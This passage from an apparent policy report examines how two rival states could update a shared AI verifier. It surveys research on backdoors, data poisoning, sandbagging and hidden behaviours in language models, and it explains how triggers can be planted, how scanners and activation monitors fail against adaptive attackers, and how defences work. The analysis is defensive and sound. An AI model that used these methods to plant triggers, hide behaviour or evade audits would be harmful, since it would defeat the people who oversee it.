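A and B might do better, since the auditing agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models and none of its tools compared a model with an earlier version. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that habits planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than problems that arise more diffusely. They also used one adapter to teach the model the habit and another to teach it to conceal the habit, then added the two together. An inspector who examined only the second adapter would have missed the habit, so A and B should test the complete set of adapters after each update.

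A newer method uses further training as the test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small random share p of the trainable numbers change. If the model already has the behaviour in hidden form, it usually starts to show it much sooner. They measure

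R = (score with a share p free to change) / (score with all of them free).

Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5 per cent of the adapter's numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for that behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model. Kane and colleagues also built five pairs of models that differed only in a hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of questioning did not distinguish the models in a pair, but the training test did so for all five pairs.

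Suppose A suspects that B's new adapter makes the verifier lenient towards workloads split between two sites. A could train both the old and new versions, under the same tight limit, to approve obvious split workloads. If the new version learned this far sooner, that would suggest the leniency was partly there already. A would not need to know which wording triggers the leniency, but it would need to guess the right behaviour to test. It would also need to try several values of p, because too small a share teaches neither version anything and too large a share teaches both. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so B could reasonably ask for more evidence before accepting a veto on these grounds.

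### Counting changed verdicts

The most direct check is the one in the sample envelope, which compares the two versions' verdicts on the same records. Engineers call this regression testing, because it looks for things that used to work and no longer do. A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Yan and colleagues, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), define the negative flip rate over N test cases as

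NFR = (number of cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / N.

Suppose the old verifier is right on 5,700 of the 6,000 agreed test records and a new adapter raises this to 5,760. The update might have corrected 90 mistakes and introduced 30, a negative flip rate of 0.5 per cent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides this rate by the new model's error rate. The new version makes 240 errors, so the update caused one in eight of them. If most of the 30 new mistakes concerned a record format that only B uses, A and B would have good reason to reject the new version even though it is more accurate overall. The envelope's limit of 60 changed verdicts counts corrections as well as new mistakes, so the update's 120 changes would also exceed it.

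Researchers can train a new model to make fewer negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method by Xie and colleagues that sets a cap on the rate of these flips, which may be zero, and approximates it by training the new model to imitate the old one's answers. A and B would have to use this method sparingly, since imitation could also preserve the old model's blind spots.

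An update can also make a model easier to fool without changing any of its verdicts on ordinary inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this loss of robustness as a second kind of regression. The test set should therefore include violations that each state has reworded to try to get them past the verifier.

The 3/n rule that bounded the differences in the board's trial comes from a short calculation. If the new version differs from the old one on a share p of records, the chance that n random records show no difference is

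(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an update changes the verdict on about 0.1 per cent of all records, a random sample of 3,000 has a 5 per cent chance of containing no changed verdicts. A sample with no changes therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent on the rate of change, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit rises quickly if the sample contains even a few changed verdicts.

| Changed verdicts in 3,000 random records | Highest plausible rate (95 per cent confidence) |
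|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 per cent |
| 1 | 0.16 per cent |
| 3 | 0.26 per cent |
| 6 | 0.39 per cent |

The bound does not depend on how many weights changed, so an adapter and a full retraining that both pass the 3,000 records have the same guarantee. An adapter is easier to audit mostly because A can read its few thousand training records and rebuild it at home.

The guarantee also covers only records drawn in the same way as the test set. If a type of violation makes up one record in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 will contain none about three times in four. The new version could accept every such violation and still produce a perfect result. A and B could instead test each type separately. If no verdict changes across 300 records of one type, the bound for that type is 1 per cent. Twenty types would need 6,000 records, or about 12,000 if the states want to be 95 per cent confident of all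 twenty bounds at once. Because B decides what it files, it could still devise a type of violation that these tests don't cover.

### When an adapter is not enough

An adapter works best when the base model is already capable enough and needs to learn something narrow. It cannot easily supply the general knowledge that a newer model gains from training on vast amounts of recent text, and Thinking Machines agrees that adapters fall behind on datasets of that scale. If the verifier can no longer interpret what a research run does, training an adapter on a few thousand labelled records probably won't fix the problem.

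A and B could check whether they have reached that point by training adapters of rank 8, 32 and 128 on the same data. If the larger adapters catch no more of the new violations in A's secret test set, the adapter's size is not the limit, and the states should look at the training examples or the original model. Full retraining would also be necessary if they found that the original weights leaked secrets or contained a planted blind spot, because an adapter might only cover up the problem.

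They could then either continue training all the weights of the old model or choose a newer one. Both options produce a new baseline, and a new model would bring more work:

| What the board examines | After a new adapter | After a new original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Compare the hash | Certify a new file and establish who made it |
| Test records | Count changed verdicts | Count them, and add harder records |
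| Flag threshold | Confirm that it still works | Set it again, because a score of 0.5 may mean something else |
| Protection against leaks | Repeat the tests | Repeat them and look for new ways to leak |
| Activations | Subtract old from new | Often impossible, if the two models differ in design |
| Earlier adapters | Keep or replace them | Train them again from stored examples |

A new model would almost certainly exceed the envelope's 1 per cent limit on changed verdicts, so the board would have to investigate the differences type by type. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* reports that even fine-tuning the same starting model on the old and new data together leads to a high rate of negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

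The last row of the table may cause the most trouble. An adapter works only with the weights it was trained with, so everything the old adapters taught the verifier has to be taught again. That requires all the old training examples, including any that A has kept from B to protect an informant.

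## Whether contributed data or patches can hide a blind spot

Each time A and B retrain an adapter, they need thousands of labelled records, and B will supply some of them. B gains if the verifier learns to pass B's violations, and B could wait years before exploiting that blind spot.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. A tax office buys a model that sends suspicious returns to a human auditor and approves the rest. The office is satisfied because the model is right 90 per cent of the time, but the supplier might have built in a list of favoured people whose returns always pass. Or the supplier might have arranged for any return to pass after some tiny change, such as writing the address differently, and sold that secret to tax evaders.

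B could want either of two kinds of blind spot in the verifier. A broad blind spot would cover a whole type of record, such as records of workloads split between two sites. A triggered blind spot, usually called a backdoor, would affect only records that contain a secret feature, the trigger.

### Why random tests miss a trigger

Suppose the trigger were one particular eight-character job code. Letters and digits allow about 2.8 trillion such codes, so a test on a million random records would have roughly a one in 2.8 million chance of including it. Counting changed verdicts on random records would therefore almost certainly miss the trigger, yet B could write the code on any record it filed.

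Reading a model's unprompted output doesn't help much in finding hidden behaviours. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted behaviour connected with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages the model generated without a prompt related to Harry Potter, and that one would not have triggered the behaviour.

### What cryptography makes possible

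In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how to alter a finished model so that it misbehaves only on inputs carrying a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. They proved that someone who can query the original and altered models, but can't look inside them, can't find an input on which they differ without breaking the signature scheme. If B's update contained such a backdoor, A could compare the two models' verdicts for years without finding a difference.

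That guarantee assumes that the tester sees only the model's answers, but A also has the weights. Another of their constructions stays hidden even from an inspector who has both the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. To tell the result from a clean model, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers two kinds of model far simpler than a language model. A and B could prevent this attack by choosing the random seeds jointly.

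In both constructions the attacker controls more than the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels. If training on a set S of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, then the training procedure has itself learned the trigger from S. This gives a trigger detector,

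h(x) = fires(Train(S), x),

where Train(S) is the trained model and "fires" reports whether the hidden behaviour appears on record x. A could run the same procedure on a similar set of its own, of the same size, and get a detector about as accurate. A trigger rule too complex for A to learn from examples would also be too complex for the model to learn in training.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. When the planted secret rule depended on one position in the list, it worked on 86 to 94 per cent of new cases, and a defender with the same number of examples recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than guessing.

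The result has two gaps for A and B. A needs examples of the trigger at work, and it could get them only by catching B using the trigger or by finding it by chance in its own attacks on the verifier. An existing search tool gave Kaneko's defender good enough examples for simple triggers, but most attempts failed when the trigger consisted of ten separate strings. The proof also doesn't cover training records that the attacker has crafted around its secret, and B could craft such records because it writes its own.

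Even so, it suggests that A and B should never install weights that one of them has made alone. Every cryptographic backdoor on Kaneko's list reached the model by some route other than labels. In one case, from 2024, researchers wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Under the sample envelope, both states would have to rebuild each adapter from its records and settings.

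### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their remedy to washing your hands, which removes germs that you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose n is 100 and someone has rigged the program to give the wrong answer to 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other sums:

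1. 17 + 60 = 77.
2. 25 − 60 = 65, since −35 and 65 leave the same remainder.
3. 77 + 65 = 42, which is the right answer.

The user never asked the rigged question. If the program is wrong on 15 per cent of questions, scattered at random, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer therefore quickly makes an error very unlikely.

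This works because a hard question about addition can be turned into random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers follow, or nearly follow, certain simple mathematical forms, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. No such formula determines whether a run declared as weather forecasting really is one. The verifier's tasks that do follow a simple formula, such as adding up chip-hours, don't need a language model.

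The 2022 paper considers two cruder defenses. Further training might disrupt a backdoor, but the signature-based kind can be built to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan around it.

### What a few bad documents can do

The largest experiment on planting backdoors through training data came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked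 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The same pattern held when finished models were fine-tuned, which is closer to what A and B would do. The number of bad examples mattered far more than their share of the total, so A can't protect itself by diluting B's contribution with more honest records. If B supplies 2,000 of 4,000 records, 250 bad ones would be one in eight of B's records, and A may not notice them.

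The figure of 250 documents can't be assumed to hold for a verifier. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, whereas passing one kind of violation while judging everything else correctly is a subtler behaviour. Anthropic cautions that larger models and more harmful behaviours may not follow the same pattern. It also regards poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to its documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

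Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. A and B could end each retraining with a round on records they generated together, so that neither state's own records came last.

Wrong labels and odd phrases are at least visible in the data, but models can also pick up traits from lists of numbers generated by another model, which is more troubling. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original researchers found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in Qwen2.5, and others have since reported it in Google's Gemma 3. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, the adapter method, though its tests cover only open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes. If the explanation is right, the part of the verifier that either state may retrain most freely under the envelope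 is also the part most exposed to this effect.

### Scanners and auditors in 2026

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known detector, which comes from Microsoft. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. The scanner needs only the model's files. It gets the model to produce text resembling its training data, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether each one makes the model behave abnormally. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because fragments often work too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time.

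*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with a hidden fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion weights, so the verifier's size would fall within the tested range. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

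The scanner looks for triggers, so it can miss a bias that has none. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that it flagged none of 18 models that had been deliberately biased on a whole task without a trigger phrase. Their median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of clean models. A verifier that treated all split workloads leniently would have this kind of flaw. A's tests could easily catch it, as long as A thought to test split workloads.

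Detectors also do badly against attackers who know about them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested a method that reads the weights without running the model. The method recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but succeeded in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it. B would be an adapting attacker, since each state would presumably know which detectors the other planned to use.

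Alternatively, A and B could look for the moment when the hidden behaviour starts. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that read a model's activations and nearly always correctly predicted whether a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. A and B could run such a monitor on every record inside the sealed facility. However, the classifiers worked on models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose, and a model that B had prepared with the monitor in mind may be harder to read.

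People who started with no clues have not done much better than programs. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants got the full weights and could query the models and read their activations. Another contestant, tushard, relays the outcome in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Three people fully solved one model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

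Contestants also found suspicious behaviour that nobody had planted. In tushard's tests, telling one model that the current year was 2025 made it write a password check that stored passwords in plain text. When told it was 2026, it wrote a safer version. The effect was repeatable, but it was not the planted backdoor. If A found a quirk like that in an update from B, it would probably veto the update, and B would have no good way to prove that the quirk was an accident.

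A similar problem arose when researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic set up an audit of five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors could not reliably identify those models. Extra training brought out the hidden ability but risked wrongly flagging models that were not underperforming on purpose.

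### Fifty models and a vote

The final report of a US research programme on hidden triggers, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), concludes that security needs overlapping defences at every stage of the supply chain. Some of these limit what bad data can do, whether or not anyone detects them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one that comes with a proof. For A and B it would work like this:

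1. A program computes a hash of each training record and uses it to sort the 4,000 records into 50 parts of about 80.
2. The facility trains 50 adapters, each on one part only, all from the same starting model.
3. Each of the 50 resulting models reads a new record and votes.
4. The verifier flags the record if most of them do.

Suppose 38 models flag a record and 12 pass it. In the worst case, bad data in a part turns that model's vote from "flag" to "pass". After t such changes the vote is 38 − t to 12 + t, so the flag survives as long as

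38 − t > 12 + t, or t < 13.

The flag therefore survives 12 corrupted parts, whatever the bad records contain. Thirteen corrupted parts would produce a tie, which the agreement could count as a flag. An added record lands in one part, but altering a record changes its hash and may move it to another part, which would corrupt two. The flag is thus safe against 12 added records or six altered ones.

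But B supplies half the data, so the hash would scatter its 2,000 records over all 50 parts, about 40 in each, and the proof would guarantee nothing. The states could instead keep B's records in 25 parts and A's in the other 25. Even then, if the 25 models trained on B's records all voted to pass, the other 25 could not form a majority to flag. The method protects the verifier well when a rogue engineer slips in a few records, but poorly when a government provides half of them.

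A flag would be more likely to survive if some of the data came from neither state alone. If A and B each filled 15 parts and the other 20 held jointly generated records, B would control only 15 votes. A flag would need to start with at least 41 of the 50 votes to survive all 15 switching.

Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only 80 records. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test verdicts against more than 500 added images when the task was reading handwritten digits, but against only nine on small colour photographs, a harder task. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting each record help train several models in a planned pattern. There may be little room for further improvement. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes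 that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n bad ones among N. With 4,000 records and a need for 80, the limit would be about 50 bad records, and the vote already comes within a constant factor of it.

The proof covers only the training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends it to backdoors by assuming that a trigger works only if someone has poisoned the training data. If the starting model already had a blind spot, all 50 adapters would probably inherit it. The computing load is manageable by comparison. Fifty adapters of 48 megabytes take up 2.4 gigabytes beside one copy of the 16-gigabyte model, but the facility would have to read every record 50 times.

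### One model for each state

A simpler arrangement works better for two large contributors. A and B each train a model on their own data alone, and the verifier flags a record if either model flags it. No matter how B poisons its data, it can't stop A's model from flagging a record. A can also use its informants' evidence without showing it to B.

The price is more false alarms. Suppose one model trained on both states' records would wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless ones. A's model has never seen the formats that only B uses, so it might wrongly flag 5 per cent of B's records, while B's own model flags 2 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of harmless records that at least one of them flags is

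1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9 per cent.

On 1,000 harmless records a month, that means 69 inquiries for B, compared with 20 under joint training. The table compares the two arrangements using these invented rates. For the vote, it assumes that each state fills 25 parts and that false alarms match those of one jointly trained model.

| | Vote of 50 models | One model per state, either can flag |
|---|---|---|
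| B trains its side to pass B's violations | B can block the flag | A's model still flags them |
| B trains its side to flag A's harmless records | Needs one of A's 25 models to err too | Every one becomes an inquiry |
| False alarms per 1,000 harmless records from B | 20 | 69 |
| Training records per model | 80 | 2,000 |

The second row shows the more serious weakness of separate models, because it would let either state harass the other with inquiries. A could also train its model to flag any record that mentions a particular military site, and learn about B's programmes from the flags. A monthly limit on the inquiries each model can start would reduce both abuses. If A's model could flag at most 30 of 1,000 records a month, its flags would carry no more than about 190 bits of information. But B could use up the limit by filing many odd but harmless records in the month when it wanted to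 hide a violation.

### Filters, shared data and secret tests

Each state could also read the other's training records and strike out those it doesn't like. This should catch crude sabotage, such as B submitting split workloads labelled "compliant", because A's officials can see the label and object. Filtering is much weaker against poisoned data that looks innocent. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that such poisoned data survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that had another model reword every example. They advise auditing the trained model as well.

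If both states generate records with a shared program, B cannot craft individual examples, but it can still omit its own cheating methods from the program.

Secret tests are the best remedy for that, and for broad blind spots in general. If B's data had made the verifier pass half of all split workloads, the verifier would flag all ten of ten secret test records of that type only about one time in 1,000. A can only test for types it has thought of, so its tests should concentrate on whatever B would most like to hide.

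A can't guess a specific trigger, but B has to put it into real filings to benefit from it. The sealed facility could therefore copy each record that B files, change the copy so that it plainly breaks a limit, and run the copy through the verifier. If the verifier passes the copy, something else in the record is probably suppressing the flag. The facility would only need to release the monthly number of such passes.

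This test fails if the trigger depends on details that the facility changes, as a signature-based trigger would, because a signature is valid for only one exact input. By Kaneko's argument, B could hardly use labels to teach the model to check signatures, which is another reason to refuse finished weights.

The facility could also leave less room for triggers by running each record through a small frozen program before the model reads it. In the 2022 paper's main example, a bank's loan model approves anyone who changes a few of the last digits of the requested amount. The program could round chip-hours, write every address in one format and reject any job code that is not on an agreed list. B would know these rules and could look for a trigger that survives them, but it would have far fewer places to hide one.

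### Patches that people can read

Code is easier to defend than data, because an engineer can see what a line does. Suppose B's patch for two-line chip counts keeps only the first four digits of each number. The verifier would read 12,000 chips as 1,200. A's tests would miss this if they included no run on 10,000 chips or more, but an engineer reading the patch carefully would ask why it stops at four digits.

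That reader needs a patch short enough to understand completely. A and B could refuse any patch of more than, say, 200 lines, and any that contains compiled files or large tables of numbers. Each patch would make one change, and engineers from both states would separately write down what it does, then compare their descriptions. If B wanted to rewrite 20,000 lines, it would have to do so in at least 100 patches or submit the rewrite to the joint board as a new baseline.

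The limit would slow honest work, and B could spread a harmful change over several patches that each look harmless. For example, one patch might shorten the field that stores chip counts, and another might begin to rely on that field months later. Reviewers would therefore have to read the whole changed program periodically, which is possible only if A and B keep it small.

The board would have to test a new written instruction for the model as thoroughly as a new adapter, even if the instruction is only a page long and both states can read every word. A sentence such as "weather models often need unusually large runs" is true and sounds helpful, but it might teach the verifier to pass exactly the runs that A's informant reported. Nobody can tell by reading such a hint how broadly a language model will apply it.

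## Whether a rival can repeat and check a training run

Nobody can check an adapter by reading it, as A and B could with a short patch. The safest rule is that neither state installs new weights until both have trained them separately and got the same hash. This is very hard with ordinary training software, because two engineers can start from the same model, records and random seeds, follow the same instructions honestly, and still end up with different files.

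### Why identical runs give different weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order of an addition can change its result. In double precision, a format that keeps about 16 significant digits,

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0.

In the second sum, the computer lacks the precision to store −10¹⁶ + 1 exactly, so it rounds the result to −10¹⁶ and loses the 1.

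Training a language model involves an enormous number of sums. A single entry in the result of a matrix multiplication may be the total of 4,096 products, and an AI chip splits the additions among many parallel units. The order in which the partial sums are combined depends on the chip's design, how many chips share the work, and sometimes which unit finishes first. Because of rounding, a different order can change the last digit of the total. The next adjustment to the weights then starts from slightly different values, and the repeated run diverges from the original.

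*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other reasons a repeated training run can produce different weights. Some hardware rounds once when computing a × b + c, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, but Nvidia's keep them. The same seed gives different random numbers on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip and an ordinary processor. Training software also chooses among several routines for the same operation, so a library upgrade can change the weights even when the hardware stays the same.

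The same training run can give very different results on different makers' chips. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia chips, using the makers' own routines for the main calculations. The training error differed from the first step, typically by about 1 per cent and at worst by 13 or 20 per cent, depending on the training text. Using the same kind of chip doesn't always remove the differences. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of models whose weights take only two values, reports that runs with identical seeds and settings still ended with slightly different errors, and that rounding could decide whether an unstable run stalled.

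The differences often have little practical effect. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights answered the same requests on two types of Nvidia chip, with the same server software. The wording differed in about 58 per cent of calls, but accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point, and all the conclusions that the researchers rechecked still held.

When A's and B's hashes differ, A can't tell whether B's chips rounded differently or B's engineers altered something. If the two states agreed to ignore small differences, B could hide a deliberate change among them.

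### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish a deterministic computation, which gives the same result every time on the same machine, from a reproducible one, which gives the same bits on different hardware. Determinism adds much less overhead. Rhyner and colleagues report that Nvidia's deterministic mode for large training runs adds only 2 per cent to the running time, but it works only if nobody changes the chips or how the work is divided among them. A and B could buy identical machines and use that mode, as long as the manufacturer kept making them and A's export rules let B have them.

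Inference, the running of a finished model, can also give varying results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that users can get different answers to the same input even when the underlying calculations are deterministic, because a busy server groups requests into batches and the batch size affects the rounding. The company wrote routines that give the same result at any batch size, but they took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. The shared verifier avoids this problem because it reads one record at a time. It would still have to give the same verdict in the facility as on the copies each state tests at home, which may use different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia chip, though the tests covered only one type of layer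 in the model.

For training on different hardware, the most direct remedy is to fix the order of addition. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a library called RepOps that does this. A matrix multiplication computes many separate totals. RepOps always adds the products within each total in the same sequence, but it lets the chip compute many totals at once because their order doesn't affect the result. With RepOps, training an adapter for a model with eight billion weights, the verifier's size, took about 2.3 times as long as with ordinary software.

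Arun and colleagues also describe a rounding scheme by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh. The trainer calculates in double precision and then rounds each result to the usual 32 bits, which removes most discrepancies. A few results fall so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round them differently, so the trainer records which way it rounded them, and whoever repeats the run follows the record. This adds only 20 to 40 per cent to the running time, but the records for a model with 1.5 billion weights took up 18 megabytes per step. The scheme also assumes that all discrepancies stay within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee.

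Rhyner and colleagues avoid rounding almost entirely. Their method, CertiSum, uses a 4-bit number format in which every value is one of a few simple numbers, such as 0, 0.5, 1.5 or 6, multiplied by a power of two. Each product aₖbₖ is then a whole number of some tiny unit, and the chip can add whole numbers exactly as long as they stay below 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If

Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴,

no partial total can ever need rounding, so every order of addition gives the same answer. In one test 99.2 per cent of the sums met this condition. CertiSum checks it cheaply during training and uses slower exact methods where the check fails or would rarely succeed.

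With this method, the 200 steps, including the final weights, were bit-for-bit identical on AMD and Nvidia chips, whether run on one chip or four. The results on AMD chips also stayed identical when the researchers changed the number of chips and how the work was split between them partway through a run.

| Method | What gives identical bits | Time compared with the ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
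| Nvidia's deterministic mode | Repeated training on the same set-up | 1.02 times |
| Thinking Machines Lab's routines | Inference at any batch size | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| RepOps, training an adapter | Training on different Nvidia chips | 2.3 times |
| RepOps, as OPEN-1B used it | Training on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
| CertiSum | Training on AMD and Nvidia chips, in varying numbers | 1.1 to 1.6 times on larger inputs |

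The comparisons are rough, because each team chose its own baseline. None of this work reports tests on Chinese AI chips, which one of the states might insist on using.

The largest run built for exact repetition appears to be OPEN-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues trained at the company Gensyn. The model has 1.61 billion weights and learned from 400 billion tokens on 48 Nvidia chips over about 28 days. The team published the whole dataset, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a copy of the model after every hundred steps. Anyone can replay a chosen step on a single chip, or even on an ordinary processor, and compare the result's hash with the published one. Faults interrupted the run several times, and the steps the team repeated after restarting from a saved copy served as a check.

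Donaghy and colleagues don't report a second complete run, however. The slow arithmetic also limited the amount of training. A comparable open model trained on ten times as much text averaged 31.9 on the same tests, against 25.4 for OPEN-1B. A and B would need far fewer steps to train an adapter, but nobody appears to have shown yet that two rival organisations can independently train a useful language model and get the same file.

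### What full repetition would cost

OPEN-1B gives a basis for estimating how much computing each state would need. Its 48 chips processed about 169,000 tokens a second, or about 3,500 per chip, with a hash at every step. The verifier's model has five times as many weights, so each chip might process 700 tokens a second.

Suppose the two states train an adapter with three passes over 4,000 records of 1,000 tokens each. One chip would process those 12 million tokens in just under five hours. The table adds two larger jobs and assumes that one chip costs three dollars an hour.

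| What each state repeats | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adapter | 12 million | 5 | $15 |
| Further training of all the weights | 10 billion | 4,000 | $12,000 |
| Training a new model from scratch | 4 trillion | 1.6 million | $5 million |

These order-of-magnitude figures account for OPEN-1B's slow arithmetic. Training fifty voting adapters would cost no more than training one, because each record would train only one of the fifty. Even the cost in the last row is less than a hundredth of what the test-ban organisation has spent on its stations. In the first two cases, staff would probably cost more than chips, since each state needs engineers who can keep an exact copy of the other's software working.

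Money is therefore a weak excuse for refusing to repeat an update. In the last case, the data is a more likely obstacle, because both governments would have to hold four trillion tokens of text and satisfy themselves that nobody had poisoned it.

### Finding the step where two runs part

Suppose both states repeat the run and their hashes don't match. Each will suspect the other, and repeating the whole run a second time would only produce the same two answers. They can find the cause with a search by halves, provided that each has kept a hash of its training state after every step. For a run of a million steps it works like this:

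1. The hashes agree at the start and disagree at the end.
2. The states compare their hashes for step 500,000.
3. If these match, the runs parted in the second half. If they don't, the runs parted in the first half.
4. They compare the middle of that half, and so on.

Each comparison halves the number of steps the two states have to search. Since 2²⁰ is a little over a million, about 20 rounds narrow a million steps to a single one that both states started with identical weights and finished with different ones. They rerun that step to see whose result is right. The adapter run would have only 1,500 steps if the software handled eight records at a time, so 11 rounds would be enough, and the officials could make the comparisons by telephone.

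Before the search, each state has to commit to its hashes by sending the other a single short hash of the full list. Otherwise B could make up its answers as the search went along.

Computer scientists call the general idea refereed delegation. It was meant for customers who pay two companies to do the same calculation and can't repeat it themselves. Arun and colleagues adapted it to training and proved that the customer ends up with the right result as long as at least one company is honest. In their version, the companies save perhaps 20 checkpoints rather than every step, find the two consecutive checkpoints between which their results diverge, rerun that stretch while saving 20 more, and continue until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step. They repeat less than 6 per cent of the run in total. With 100 checkpoints they would repeat about 1 per cent, but for a model of the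 verifier's size the checkpoints would take up several terabytes.

A and B would need to save storage that way only for a full retraining. An adapter and the running averages its training program keeps come to about 240 megabytes, so saving them at all 1,500 steps would take about 360 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

The search can continue within a training step, which consists of many separate operations. Each trainer hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation. The runs diverge at the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs, and the referee has to repeat only that one. If the trainers instead disagree about an input, such as which record the step used, the honest trainer can use a tree of hashes to show quickly what the agreed state contained.

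Arun and colleagues note that the two sides can break an operation into even smaller pieces. For a matrix multiplication, they could narrow the dispute to a single sum of 4,096 products. The 1970s processor in Kütt and Glaser's information barrier could compute that sum in about eight seconds, even if each multiply-and-add step took 2,000 cycles. A and B could then settle the dispute without trusting a modern chip, although they would still need to agree on the exact rounding rules for the old processor.

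A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as A's engineers installing the wrong version of a library or one of B's chips being faulty. The method works only with reproducible arithmetic. On ordinary software, two honest runs would diverge at the first step, and the search would attribute the error to whichever state's chip rounded differently from the referee's.

It also can't find anything wrong with inputs that both states have accepted, such as poisoned records.

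### When one state cannot repeat the run

All of this assumes that both states hold the training records. If A withholds some of them to protect an informant, B can't repeat the run at home, and the two would have to train the adapter on a machine that both guard. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" for rerunning parts of another country's large workloads. But an adapter that trains on one chip in five hours needs a much smaller installation.

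B might instead ask to check a random selection of steps, but this works poorly against a careful cheat. A could train honestly for 1,499 of the 1,500 steps and use the other one to swap in weights it had prepared earlier. If B checks 75 steps, it has a 5 per cent chance of picking that one.

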